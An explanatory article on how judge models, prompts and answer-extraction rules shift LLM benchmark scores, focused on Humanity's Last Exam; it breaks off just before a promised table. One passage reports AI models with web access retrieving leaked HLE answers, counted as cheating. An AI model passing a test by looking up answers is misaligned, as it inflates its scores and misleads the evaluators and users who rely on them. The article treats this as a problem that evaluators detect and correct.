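# How the judge model, the prompt and the answer-extraction rule change AI benchmark scores

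## How a written answer becomes a benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers and independent testers give a model the questions, mark each response right or wrong, and publish the percentage it got right. Companies quote these scores when they release a new model, and researchers use them to track progress. One prominent example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts.

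A benchmark score depends on both the model and the grader, the person or program that marks the model's answers. Models answer in prose, sometimes pages of it, so the grader has to find the final answer and decide whether it agrees with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. People are too slow and expensive to do this for every model and every question, so evaluators leave most of it to software. The software makes mistakes, some of them large enough to change which model scores higher.

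### One question from prompt to percentage

A carpenter cuts a one-metre rod into three equal pieces. How long is each piece, in metres? The reference answer is 1/3, which nobody would dispute.

The evaluator first writes a test prompt, which contains the question and instructions for answering it. The wording isn't standardized, even for a single exam. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam with 198 questions. Two require the last line to be "Answer:" followed by a letter. The instructions in OpenAI's code for its gpt-oss models require a letter but don't specify where to put it. In a popular library from the group EleutherAI, the only instruction is to think step by step.

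Suppose the prompt for the rod asks for a last line beginning with "Answer:". The model writes a paragraph of working and ends with "Answer: 1/3". In the next step, answer extraction, a program searches for the word "Answer:" and keeps what follows. It removes stray spaces and symbols, compares "1/3" with the reference "1/3", and records a mark of 1 because they match. The evaluator repeats this for every question and averages the marks. A model with 1,250 marks of 1 on a 2,500-question exam scores 50%.

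### Where a correct answer loses its mark

The model might do the same working but end with "so each piece is a third of a metre", leaving out the "Answer:" line. According to the *Scoring Policy* of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), two of the standard extraction functions in its evaluation software, Inspect, mark a response incorrect when they do not find the expected pattern, and the response still counts in the average. This is defensible because the model did not follow an instruction, but the score then measures format compliance as well as arithmetic, and it depends more on format when the pattern is stricter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

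Extraction can also damage an answer it finds. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a mathematics grader that dropped the exponent from *a*², leaving *a*.

The grader then compares the model's answer with the reference answer, 1/3. If the model writes "Answer: 0.33", a grader that compares text finds no match with "1/3". A grader that compares numbers needs a tolerance, and the result depends on its size. With a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, 0.33333 passes and 0.33 fails, because 0.33 is off by one part in a hundred. Reasonable examiners could disagree about whether 0.33 deserves the mark, since the question did not say how many decimals to give. Whoever chose the tolerance decided the matter, perhaps without having considered this question. The answer "33.3 cm" is also correct to three figures, but a program that strips the unit and compares 33.3 with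 1/3 rejects it.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often graders reject correct answers because of such differences in writing. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems without changing the mathematics and gave the rewrites to four graders, so every rejection was a grading error. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates came from two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, and these configurations disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the cases. The difficulty of the mathematics had little to do with the rejections. Both configurations accept one half written as a formula but reject the same formula followed by a full stop. When a unit followed the number, one configuration accepted half of the answers and the other accepted all of them. When the words "The answer is" came first, they accepted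 28.2% and 39.6%.

These rates were measured on manufactured rewrites. Real models do not produce every variant equally often, and Xin does not estimate the effect on any model's score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used real responses in *TinyV*. They gave a large set of mathematics problems to a small reasoning model and kept the 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had rejected. Two language models then rechecked each response, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models agreed that it was. By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one error. The wrongly rejected answers included 85.71 for 600/7, 18.8 for 18.8°, and 1.3% for 1.27%.

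The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so by itself it is a poor measure of what share of all correct answers the grader wrongly rejected. If a model solves nearly every problem, the grader rejects few of its responses, and many of those could be correct even if grading errors are rare.

### Where a wrong answer gains one

A lenient rule can easily cause the opposite mistake, marking a wrong answer correct. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes a function in Inspect that checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. If the model misreads the rod question and writes, "One might say 1/3, but three cuts make four pieces, so each is 1/4," the function marks the response correct because it contains "1/3". It would also match a reference answer of 7 to a response of 17.

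A grader's numerical tolerance can also be wrong for the type of problem. One of the four graders in Xin's audit allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it rejects 0.33 for 1/3 but accepts 10,001 for 10,000. On test answers that were off by one, it rejected all those it could judge where the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all those where it was 10,000 or more. This tolerance is far too loose for a counting problem, where 10,001 is wrong, but may be too tight for a length given as a rounded decimal.

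A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Both terms refer to the final answer, so a model that reaches the correct answer, 1/3, by faulty reasoning has answered correctly on a short-answer exam. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that an examiner who wanted valid reasoning would call the same mark a false acceptance.

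### Rules and judges

All the graders described so far are rule-based. A program finds the final answer by pattern matching and compares it with the reference answer, either as text or algebraically. These graders are cheap to run, and they always give the same response the same mark if the software and settings don't change. When they err, it is mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based graders on four mathematics datasets, using the language model GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. Nearly all the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the grader and dataset.

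Rules work best when an answer can be written in only a few ways. Multiple-choice exams ensure this, but they also let a model guess or recognize an answer it would not have found alone. Without the options, a grader has to handle whatever the model writes, such as a chemical name, a list, a sentence or a formula in unfamiliar notation. Rules work poorly for such answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, rule-based graders accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

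*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based grader accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct, with the most losses on lists and text. The grader even had trouble with multiple-choice questions when a model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter. Some of the answers were presumably wrong, since Gemini also makes mistakes, so the grader probably performed somewhat better than the figure suggests.

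The alternative is a judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. The evaluator writes a judge prompt, which usually contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and asks for a verdict. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect copies the reference answer or a marking criterion from the dataset into a template, between markers that show where it begins and ends. A competent judge can recognise that "33.3 cm", "a third of a metre" and "1/3" are the same length, even if nobody foresaw those wordings. It can also extract the answer itself. Epoch AI gives the example of SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, where a second model extracts the answer and grades it. HLE, where most questions call for a short free-form answer, also uses a judge.

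*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 2,000 human-labelled responses, half of them correct and half wrong. Math-Verify agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of numerical answers but only 8.6% of text answers, and on 45.9% overall. GPT-4o as judge reached 93.15% overall, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reached 95.8%. A grader that rejected everything would have scored 50% on this set, well above 8.6%, so the researchers probably counted a response as an error whenever Math-Verify could not process it. Math-Verify was also built for mathematics, not for comparing sentences. The judges' advantage on free-form answers is still too large for these two factors to explain.

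When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer from the judge prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. A judge that has the reference answer only needs to check whether two answers agree, which is usually easier than solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. They list exceptions, including a trained scoring model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Besides reducing the number of errors, replacing rules with a judge can therefore turn a score that was too low into one that is too high.

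### What grading errors do to a score

Two numbers describe a grader's errors on a given exam and model. Let s be the share of correct answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0. If p is the model's true accuracy, then on average

reported accuracy = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The first term counts correct answers that were marked correct, and the second counts wrong answers that were marked correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states the formula in medical screening terms, where s is a test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

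The table shows the resulting benchmark score at four levels of true accuracy for a good judge, one that accepts 97% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The last column gives the sampling error on 2,500 questions, for comparison later.

| True accuracy | Marks from correct answers | Marks from wrong answers | Reported accuracy | Shift in points | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
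| 5% | 4.85 | 1.90 | 6.75% | +1.75 | ±0.9 |
| 40% | 38.80 | 1.20 | 40.0% | 0 | ±1.9 |
| 50% | 48.50 | 1.00 | 49.5% | −0.5 | ±2.0 |
| 90% | 87.30 | 0.20 | 87.5% | −2.5 | ±1.2 |

The judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 5% gives 95 wrong answers in every 100, so even a low rate of false acceptance inflates its score. More than a quarter of the answers counted as correct in its reported 6.75% are wrong. A highly accurate model gives hardly any wrong answers, so false rejections outnumber false acceptances. The two errors cancel when the true accuracy p equals f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and s is the share of correct answers it accepts. For this judge, that is 40%. Lee and colleagues show the same pattern with a much worse judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30%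 of wrong ones. It inflates the score of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and deflates the score of any model above that.

Because the two kinds of error can cancel, a poor grader can produce an almost exactly correct score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in which a rule-based grader had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a judge had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. If these rates are defined in the same way as s and f, a model with a true accuracy of 67% would score 60.0% under the rules and 67.2% under the judge, even though the judge makes far more mistakes.

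Such a judge can be recognized by how much it shrinks the differences between models' scores. When s and f are the same for every model, the false-acceptance term cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by s − f. For the good judge that factor is 0.95, so a true gap of 10 points is reported as 9.5. For the MATH-500 judge it is about 0.5, so the same gap is reported as about 5. Both judges still rank the models correctly as long as s is larger than f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same factor and uses it to measure a judge's quality, since a smaller factor means the judge's marks preserve less of the real difference between models.

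### When the errors differ between models

Grading errors don't change a ranking if they affect all models equally, but they often affect some models more than others. One model may usually write "1/3" and another "33.3 cm", and a rule-based grader will reject the second model's answers more often, even when they are equally good. A judge model may also interpret one model's writing style more accurately than another's.

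Two models could both have a true accuracy of 50% and still get different scores from a grader that never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader rejects 6% of the first model's correct answers and 1% of the second's, the first scores 0.94 × 50 = 47.0% and the second 0.99 × 50 = 49.5%. A leaderboard would show the second model 2.5 points ahead.

How much such a difference matters depends on how hard the exam is. If both models' true score is 5%, the same rejection rates give 4.70% and 4.95%, a gap of a quarter of a point. Accepting wrong answers is the greater risk on such an exam. If the grader accepts 97% of correct answers from both models, but 2% of wrong answers from one and 4% from the other, they score 6.75% and 8.65%. Evaluators therefore most need to check how the grader treats wrong answers on a very hard exam, and how it treats correct answers on an exam that models have nearly mastered.

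Fiedler found that Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, but two judges each put Gemma about 12 points behind. One of them, Mistral Large, accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct responses and only 75% of Gemma's. The judges' task was unusually hard, however. They had to decide whether a model's reasoning led to the correct option without seeing its final answer letter or an answer key. Both accepted a large share of the wrong responses, far more than one would expect from a judge with a reference answer. The case shows that unequal errors can reverse a ranking, but the size of the reversal does not carry over to an exam like HLE.

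### Sampling error and grading bias

Evaluators who publish a margin of error usually mean sampling error. An exam's questions are a selection from all those its makers might have asked, and the model would have scored a little differently on another selection. For n questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy near 50%, that is ±2 points for 2,500 questions and ±7 for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output) and got averages from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, it could not distinguish that spread from random variation.

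On 2,500 questions, the good judge's half-point shift at 50% is well inside the sampling error. Its 1.75-point shift at a true 5% is about twice the sampling error, which shrinks as scores approach zero. The false lead of 2.5 points is larger than the sampling error on either score, but smaller than the sampling error on the difference between two independent scores, about ±2.8 points. Two models that answer the same questions tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the sampling error on the difference, so a reader could easily mistake the lead for a real one.

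Adding questions would not remove the false lead. With 10,000 questions the sampling error near 50% falls to ±1 point, and with 250,000 to ±0.2, but the two equal models still score 47.0% and 49.5%, so the lead would only become statistically significant. Lee and colleagues note that, in general, sampling uncertainty vanishes as the number of questions grows, while the judge's bias does not shrink. To remove the false lead, an evaluator has to change the grader, or have people mark a sample of each model's responses, estimate s and f from that sample, and correct the scores.

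## Humanity's Last Exam: the official grading procedure and its change of judge

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 2,500 public questions designed for automatic grading, around 14% of which include an image. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options, so for roughly 600 questions the grader only needs to compare letters. The other 1,900 or so call for a short answer, such as a number, a name or a formula, and the grader has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer.

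The researchers call these 1,900 questions "exact-match", although their judge does not require identical wording. They asked contributors for short, checkable answers and refused open-ended questions. Some contributors made the comparison easier by specifying the format of the answer. A question about a small bone in a hummingbird's tail ends with "Answer with a number", and a chemistry question specifies the notation for each step of a reaction. Another contributor asks for all the closed syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Psalms without saying how to write them, so the judge may have to compare Hebrew script with a Latin transcription.

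### The test prompt

The evaluators give every model the same short instructions in a system prompt, a standing message that comes before the question. If a model does not take a system prompt, they put the instructions in the user's message. The response must have three labelled parts: an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. On short-answer questions, the answer is labelled "Exact Answer" and should be succinct and final. The evaluators set the temperature to zero where the model allows it.

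Because no program searches for the "Exact Answer" label, a response that leaves it out can still be marked correct if the judge finds the answer elsewhere in the response.

The model's stated confidence does not affect its accuracy score. Phan and colleagues use it to calculate a second published score, the calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its success rate. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, which means it was usually very confident even though nearly all its answers were wrong.

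### The judge prompt, field by field

The judge receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer, but not the worked solution that each contributor had to submit. It fills in four fields: the extracted answer, its reasoning, a verdict and the model's confidence. The evaluators use structured decoding, which restricts the judge's output to these fields, so the scoring program can read the verdict directly without pattern matching that could fail. This guarantees the output's format, but the content can still be wrong.

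In the first field, `extracted_final_answer`, the judge copies the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there is no exact, final answer. A response to the rod question that mentions 1/3 but concludes with 1/4 should yield 1/4. The reference answer comes after this instruction, but the judge reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the reference answer could influence which value it extracts from a response that doesn't clearly choose between two.

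In the `reasoning` field, the judge explains whether the extracted answer differs meaningfully from the reference answer. The judge must not solve the problem, comment on its background or argue for another answer. This rule prevents the judge from overruling a correct reference answer with its own wrong solution. It also requires the judge to follow the reference answer when that answer is wrong, as it is for some HLE questions.

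The judge puts its verdict in the `correct` field. The verdict is "yes" if the answers match, or if a numerical answer is within a small margin of error, and "no" if there is any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence. It comes after the reasoning because a language model generates text in order, so the reasoning influences the verdict.

The judge copies the model's stated confidence into the last field, `confidence`, or enters 100 if there is none. A model that never stated a confidence would therefore count as 100% confident in every answer, and if its accuracy were 5%, its calibration error would be 95%.

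### What counts as a small margin

The prompt does not define "a small margin of error", so HLE's judge sets the tolerance separately for each response, whereas a rule-based grader uses a fixed one. On the official leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs warns that different judges and prompts could lead to small differences on edge cases, such as what precision is acceptable. It encourages other evaluators to document both the judge and the prompt.

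An invented physics question shows how two judges could disagree. It asks for the period, in seconds, of a one-metre pendulum released from an angle of 30 degrees, and the reference answer is 2.04. The usual textbook formula gives 2.01 but holds only for small swings, and the question tests whether a model corrects for the wider swing. One model makes the correction and rounds its result to 2.0, while another omits the correction and answers 2.01.

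The same prompt could justify a lenient tolerance, such as 2%, or a strict one, such as 1%. At 2%, the judge would accept 2.0, which is reasonable because the question did not say how many digits to give and 2.04 rounds to 2.0. But it would also accept 2.01, the mistake the question was meant to catch. At 1%, the judge would reject both answers, including the one from the model that did the physics correctly.

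No margin of error would accept 2.0 and reject 2.01, because 2.01, the wrong answer, is closer to the reference answer. A judge could tell them apart by reading the explanations in the responses, but it is instructed to consider only whether the final answers match. The exam's guidelines don't resolve this either. Reviewers asked contributors to round numerical answers to at most two or three decimals, which fixes the precision of the reference answer but not of the model's answer.

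On a 2,500-question exam, 25 such cases are worth one percentage point. That is a minor difference for a model scoring 50%, but an eighth of the score for a model at 8%. The leaderboard's margins of error cover only sampling error, not the chance that another judge would have decided differently. Scale Labs lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.12% ± 1.95, and the formula for sampling error gives the same ±1.95 for that accuracy on 2,500 questions.

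### A judge that cannot answer most of the questions

The official judge is o3-mini-2025-01-31, a fixed version of a small reasoning model from OpenAI. When Phan and colleagues tested it on the exam at its high-effort setting, it answered 13.4% of the text-only questions correctly, so it grades answers to questions that it mostly cannot answer itself. The previous judge, GPT-4o, was even less able to answer them, since a slightly newer version scored about 3%.

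The judge can grade questions it couldn't answer itself because it has the reference answer. For the hummingbird question, it only has to check whether two numbers match, which it can do without being able to name or count the tendons. Having the reference answer made a large difference in Yan and colleagues' test.

Other comparisons take some expertise. Phan and colleagues print one of the judge's verdicts, on a question about a quantity that depends on a whole number *n*. The reference answer and the model's answer were

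cos(π/*n*) / [2(1 + cos(π/*n*))]  and  cot(π/*n*) / [2 cot(π/2*n*)].

The judge rewrote the cotangents with a half-angle identity, simplified the result and correctly accepted the answer. For *n* = 3, for example, both expressions equal 1/6. But the judge had to do trigonometry to establish that the expressions match, even though its instructions forbid it to solve the problem. A judge that got the identity wrong would have rejected a correct answer, and one that compared only the general look of the formulas might accept a wrong one. This one example doesn't show how often the judge handles such cases correctly, and Scale's leaderboard page gives no error rate.

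The exam results limit how often the judge could have accepted wrong answers. A model that got every question wrong would still score about 5% if the judge accepted 5% of its answers. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, so o3-mini accepted at most about 2.7% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, assuming that it accepts correct answers at least as readily as wrong ones. The true rate is probably lower, since GPT-4o presumably answered some questions correctly.

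This limit may not hold for stronger models. Their wrong answers are more likely to come from a correct method with a small error near the end, and so to resemble the reference answer, as 2.01 does in the pendulum example. The limit also does not apply to false rejections, which matter more as scores rise. By late 2026, the best score on Scale's leaderboard was 54.8%, and the judge was still the January 2025 version of o3-mini. Keeping an old judge makes scores easier to compare over time, as long as the company that runs it keeps it available.

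### From GPT-4o to o3-mini

The first official judge was GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), used in the January 2025 version of Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covered 3,000 questions. The later version of the paper, with 2,500 questions, uses o3-mini-2025-01-31. The wording of the test and judge prompts is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain any difference in scores.

Neither version explains the change of judge, and Scale's list of changes from April 2025 does not mention it. One plausible reason is that o3-mini works through a problem before it answers, while GPT-4o starts filling in the fields immediately. Working through the problem first should help with comparisons like the trigonometric one. The date in o3-mini's name also suggests that this version of the model was not available for the January paper.

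The date of the change is less clear. The February 2025 version of the paper names GPT-4o as the judge in its main text but o3-mini in its appendix. The appendix is probably correct, because Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard for the 2,700 questions then in the exam, also names o3-mini. Two of its scores, 3.07% and 8.81%, match the February paper's 3.1% for GPT-4o and 8.8% for OpenAI's o1. The researchers had probably changed the judge and updated the appendix but not yet the main text.

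The table shows the scores of four models on the three question sets. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cannot process images, so their scores cover only the text questions. The middle score for DeepSeek-R1 comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard that the company last updated two days before it announced the final question set.

| Model | 3,000 questions, judge GPT-4o | 2,700 questions, judge probably o3-mini | 2,500 questions, judge o3-mini |
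|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | not tested | 14.0% | 13.4% |

Between the February and final versions, the judge named in the main text changed from GPT-4o to o3-mini, and every score fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points. However, o3-mini had probably graded both sets of results, in which case the judge did not cause the decline, and the lower scores are not evidence that o3-mini is stricter than GPT-4o.

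The organizers did change the questions. According to Scale Labs, they removed errors that the public had reported in a bug bounty program. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, checked these by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They then replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. Even with these replacements, the exam shrank by 200 questions, so the organizers must have removed more than 200.

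Removing a question that a model gets wrong without search should raise its score slightly, because the question contributed nothing to that score. Removing a question with a wrong reference answer should have the same effect, at least for models that had answered it correctly. The decline may come from harder replacement questions, or partly from chance. o1 answered about 200 questions correctly, down from about 238, and Scale's margin of error for either score is about 1.1 points. Scale described performance on the two sets as similar.

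The judge probably changed between the first two columns of the table, but so did the question set. It shrank by 300 questions, the multiple-choice share rose from 20% to 24%, and the share with images rose from 10% to 13%. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.2 points, o1's by 0.3 and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.8. These declines are no larger than those between the second and third columns, where the judge apparently stayed the same, so the change in questions alone could account for them.

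If o3-mini differed from GPT-4o only in accepting a smaller share of wrong answers, and by the same amount for every model, all these models would have lost about the same number of points, because more than 90% of each model's answers were wrong. The declines were unequal, but they are too small and noisy to rule out this explanation.

At least one of the tested models also changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 6.2% in the January paper to 6.6% in the final one, the only increase among the seven models in both papers. The final paper used a January version of the model instead of the December one and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7.

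To isolate the judge's effect, an evaluator would have to have both judges grade the same model responses, which is called re-grading. Phan and colleagues do not report doing this. Their published scores are compatible with a small effect in either direction, or with none. A large effect is unlikely, because changes in the questions would have had to offset it for several models at once.

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a separate edition of the exam with further corrections and some harder questions. Scores on HLE-Rolling are not directly comparable with scores on the fixed 2,500 questions, even with the same judge.

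### GPT-4o and the choice of questions

Before anyone could submit a question, several models had to try it, and GPT-4o judged their answers. The later change of judge did not undo this screening. GPT-4o itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview attempted those without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

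If GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer, a question that a model had solved could pass as unsolved. The organizers knew that the automatic matching sometimes missed correct answers, so they asked reviewers to check that the models had really failed. Reviewers spent an average of three to five minutes on each question, so they probably caught the obvious cases and missed some that required expertise. A model that had solved one of the missed questions could later earn marks for it. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, but these questions may also have contributed.

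If GPT-4o marked a wrong answer as correct, a question failed the test even though no model had solved it. Reviewers saw only questions that passed, so they could not correct this mistake. The contributor could notice it, and might revise the question and try again.

Even a fairly accurate judge could have excluded many good questions in this way, because a single false acceptance was enough to reject a short-answer question. If six models all answer a question incorrectly and the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. At a rate of 2%, the chance is about 11%. Real errors are probably not independent, which would lower these figures, since a vague reference answer can mislead the judge about several responses at once.

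A judge is most likely to accept a wrong answer when it is close to the correct one, such as 2.01 when the correct answer is 2.04. The filter may therefore have removed some of the questions that are hardest to grade, which would make the final exam easier for any judge to grade than the original submissions.

The filter also lowered the scores of the models used in it. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, and random guessing on them would earn up to a fifth of that, or 4.8% overall, even with every short answer wrong. GPT-4o scored only 2.7% because it was one of the models whose failures determined which questions got in. o1 was also in the filter, but DeepSeek-R1 was not. On the text-only questions, the paper's appendix reports 8.4% for o1 and 8.6% for DeepSeek-R1. This near tie probably understates how well o1 would do on equally hard questions chosen without it, because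 the organizers chose short-answer questions that o1 had got wrong, at least in GPT-4o's judgment.

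## One exam, several graders: HLE scores from different organisations

HLE's 2,500 questions are public, so any organisation can run the exam and choose its own judge. Meta graded its model Muse Spark 1.1 with the official judge, o3-mini, according to *HLE With Tools*, LLM Reference's database of published scores. Alibaba's technical report *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) names as its judge GPT-4o, which HLE's makers had replaced with o3-mini. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) names one of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.6. The testing company Artificial Analysis does not name its judge, and its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* mentions only an "LLM equality checker" that allows small numerical differences.

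The judge's instructions vary too. In *hle*, the grading code from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, the judge sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, while the official judge answers yes or no. If the judge returns no verdict, Hazy Research's code records no mark, so the score depends on whether the evaluator counts that response as wrong or leaves it out of the average.

### Eleven scores for five models

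The table compares published scores for five model families of 2026. Effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. A question mark means the document cited for the score does not give the setting. Scale's named scores come from Scale AI's February 2026 results. The scores for three developers come from other organisations' lists, including Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Those developers' own documents may disclose more.

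| Model | Reported by | Score | Judge | Test prompt | Tools | Questions | Effort | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 59.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 | ? | none | 2,500 | max | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 64.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | ? | web and code | 2,500 | max | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis | 55.5% | unnamed model | ? | ? | 2,158, text only | max | 2026 |
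| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scale AI | 34.44% | o3-mini | official | none | 2,500 | "thinking" | Feb. 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Qwen3.8-Omni* | 40.0% | GPT-4o | ? | ? | ? | max | Sept. 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google, quoted by Anthropic | 44.4% | ? | ? | none | ? | ? | Feb. 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scale AI | 45.90% | o3-mini | official | none | not exactly 2,500 | ? | Feb. 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek, listed by LLM Reference | 37.8% | ? | ? | none | ? | max | by Oct. 2026 |
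| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | *Qwen3.8-Omni* | 33.8% | GPT-4o | ? | ? | ? | ? | Sept. 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Scale AI | 24.37% | o3-mini | official | none | probably 2,158 | ? | Feb. 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, listed by Zoom AI | 51.8% | ? | ? | yes | 2,158, text only | ? | Jan. 2026 |

Only Scale published a test prompt with its scores. Alibaba's only explanation of its HLE scores is the note "HLE: judged by GPT-4o", which doesn't specify the GPT-4o version or the judge prompt. Alibaba may also have copied the scores for other companies' models instead of running the models itself. It disclosed doing this for Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding exam in the same table, but did not state in the HLE note whether it had done the same for HLE.

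Two of Scale's scores cannot come from a single run of all 2,500 questions. Each question is worth 0.04 points, so one run can produce 24.36% or 24.40%, but not Kimi K2.5's 24.37% or Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45.90%. Kimi K2.5's score does fit the 2,158 questions without images, where 526 correct answers give 24.37%. Scale Labs lists a margin of error of ±1.81 for that score, which also matches 2,158 questions, whereas 2,500 would give ±1.68. Yet Scale Labs says on the same page that every model was tested on all public questions. Scale either left some questions out or averaged several runs.

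### Tools

The widest gap for the newest models in the table is 9 points, between Anthropic's 64.5% and Artificial Analysis's 55.5%. In its system card, Anthropic reports the 64.5% for Mythos 5 and leaves Claude Fable 5's HLE entries blank, though people often quote both figures as Fable 5 scores. The two models differ in their safeguards. Some requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some benchmarks.

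Tools explain more than half of the gap. With the same judge, Mythos 5 scored 64.5% when it could search the web and run code and 59.0% without those tools. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.1 points from tools in Anthropic's tests. Other developers often report larger gains for their own models, such as 10.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

A model with web access can also look up the answers, because people have posted HLE questions and solutions online. The judge will correctly find that a copied answer matches the reference, so evaluators need a separate safeguard. Anthropic blocks a list of web addresses, has Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong after confirming that the model retrieved it from an HLE source. LLM Reference lists four blocked sites for Meta's test of Muse Spark 1.1, far fewer than Anthropic's list contains.

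In one known case, a stricter check for cheating barely changed the score. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more cases of cheating, which together were worth 0.12 points. The effect could be much larger for a tester who blocks nothing.

### Questions without images

Leaving out the image questions usually raises a score. Zoom AI lists scores for four systems with tools, on both the full exam and the text questions alone. Kimi K2.6 rises from 54.0% to 55.5%, Kimi K2.5 from 50.2% to 51.8%, Zoom's own system from 53.0% to 55.2%, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy from 44.4% to 50.7%.

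The two scores also reveal how a system did on the 342 image questions, provided that both come from the same run:

image score = (2,500 × full score − 2,158 × text score) / 342.

This gives about 45% for Kimi K2.6 and 5% for Grok 4 Heavy. Text-only scores are therefore a point or two higher than full scores for some models and six points higher for others, so subtracting a fixed amount would not make the two comparable.

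The label *HLE Text-Only* is ambiguous. MiroMind uses it for a 500-question selection, on which scores near 50% have a sampling error of ±4.4 points. Zoom AI excludes scores on unofficial selections like this one from its leaderboard.

### What remains for the judge

Suppose a strict judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 99% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. If both grade the same responses from a model with a true accuracy of 35%, its score is 33.9% with the strict judge and 36.6% with the lenient one. At a true accuracy of 55%, the scores are 52.7% and 55.8%. Two reasonably good judges could therefore produce scores about 3 points apart. These error rates are invented because none of these organisations publishes its judge's error rates on HLE.

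The next table shows how lenient a judge would have to be for leniency alone to explain each gap. The last column gives the percentage of answers marked wrong under the lower score that the other judge would have to accept, calculated by dividing the gap by the share of answers marked wrong.

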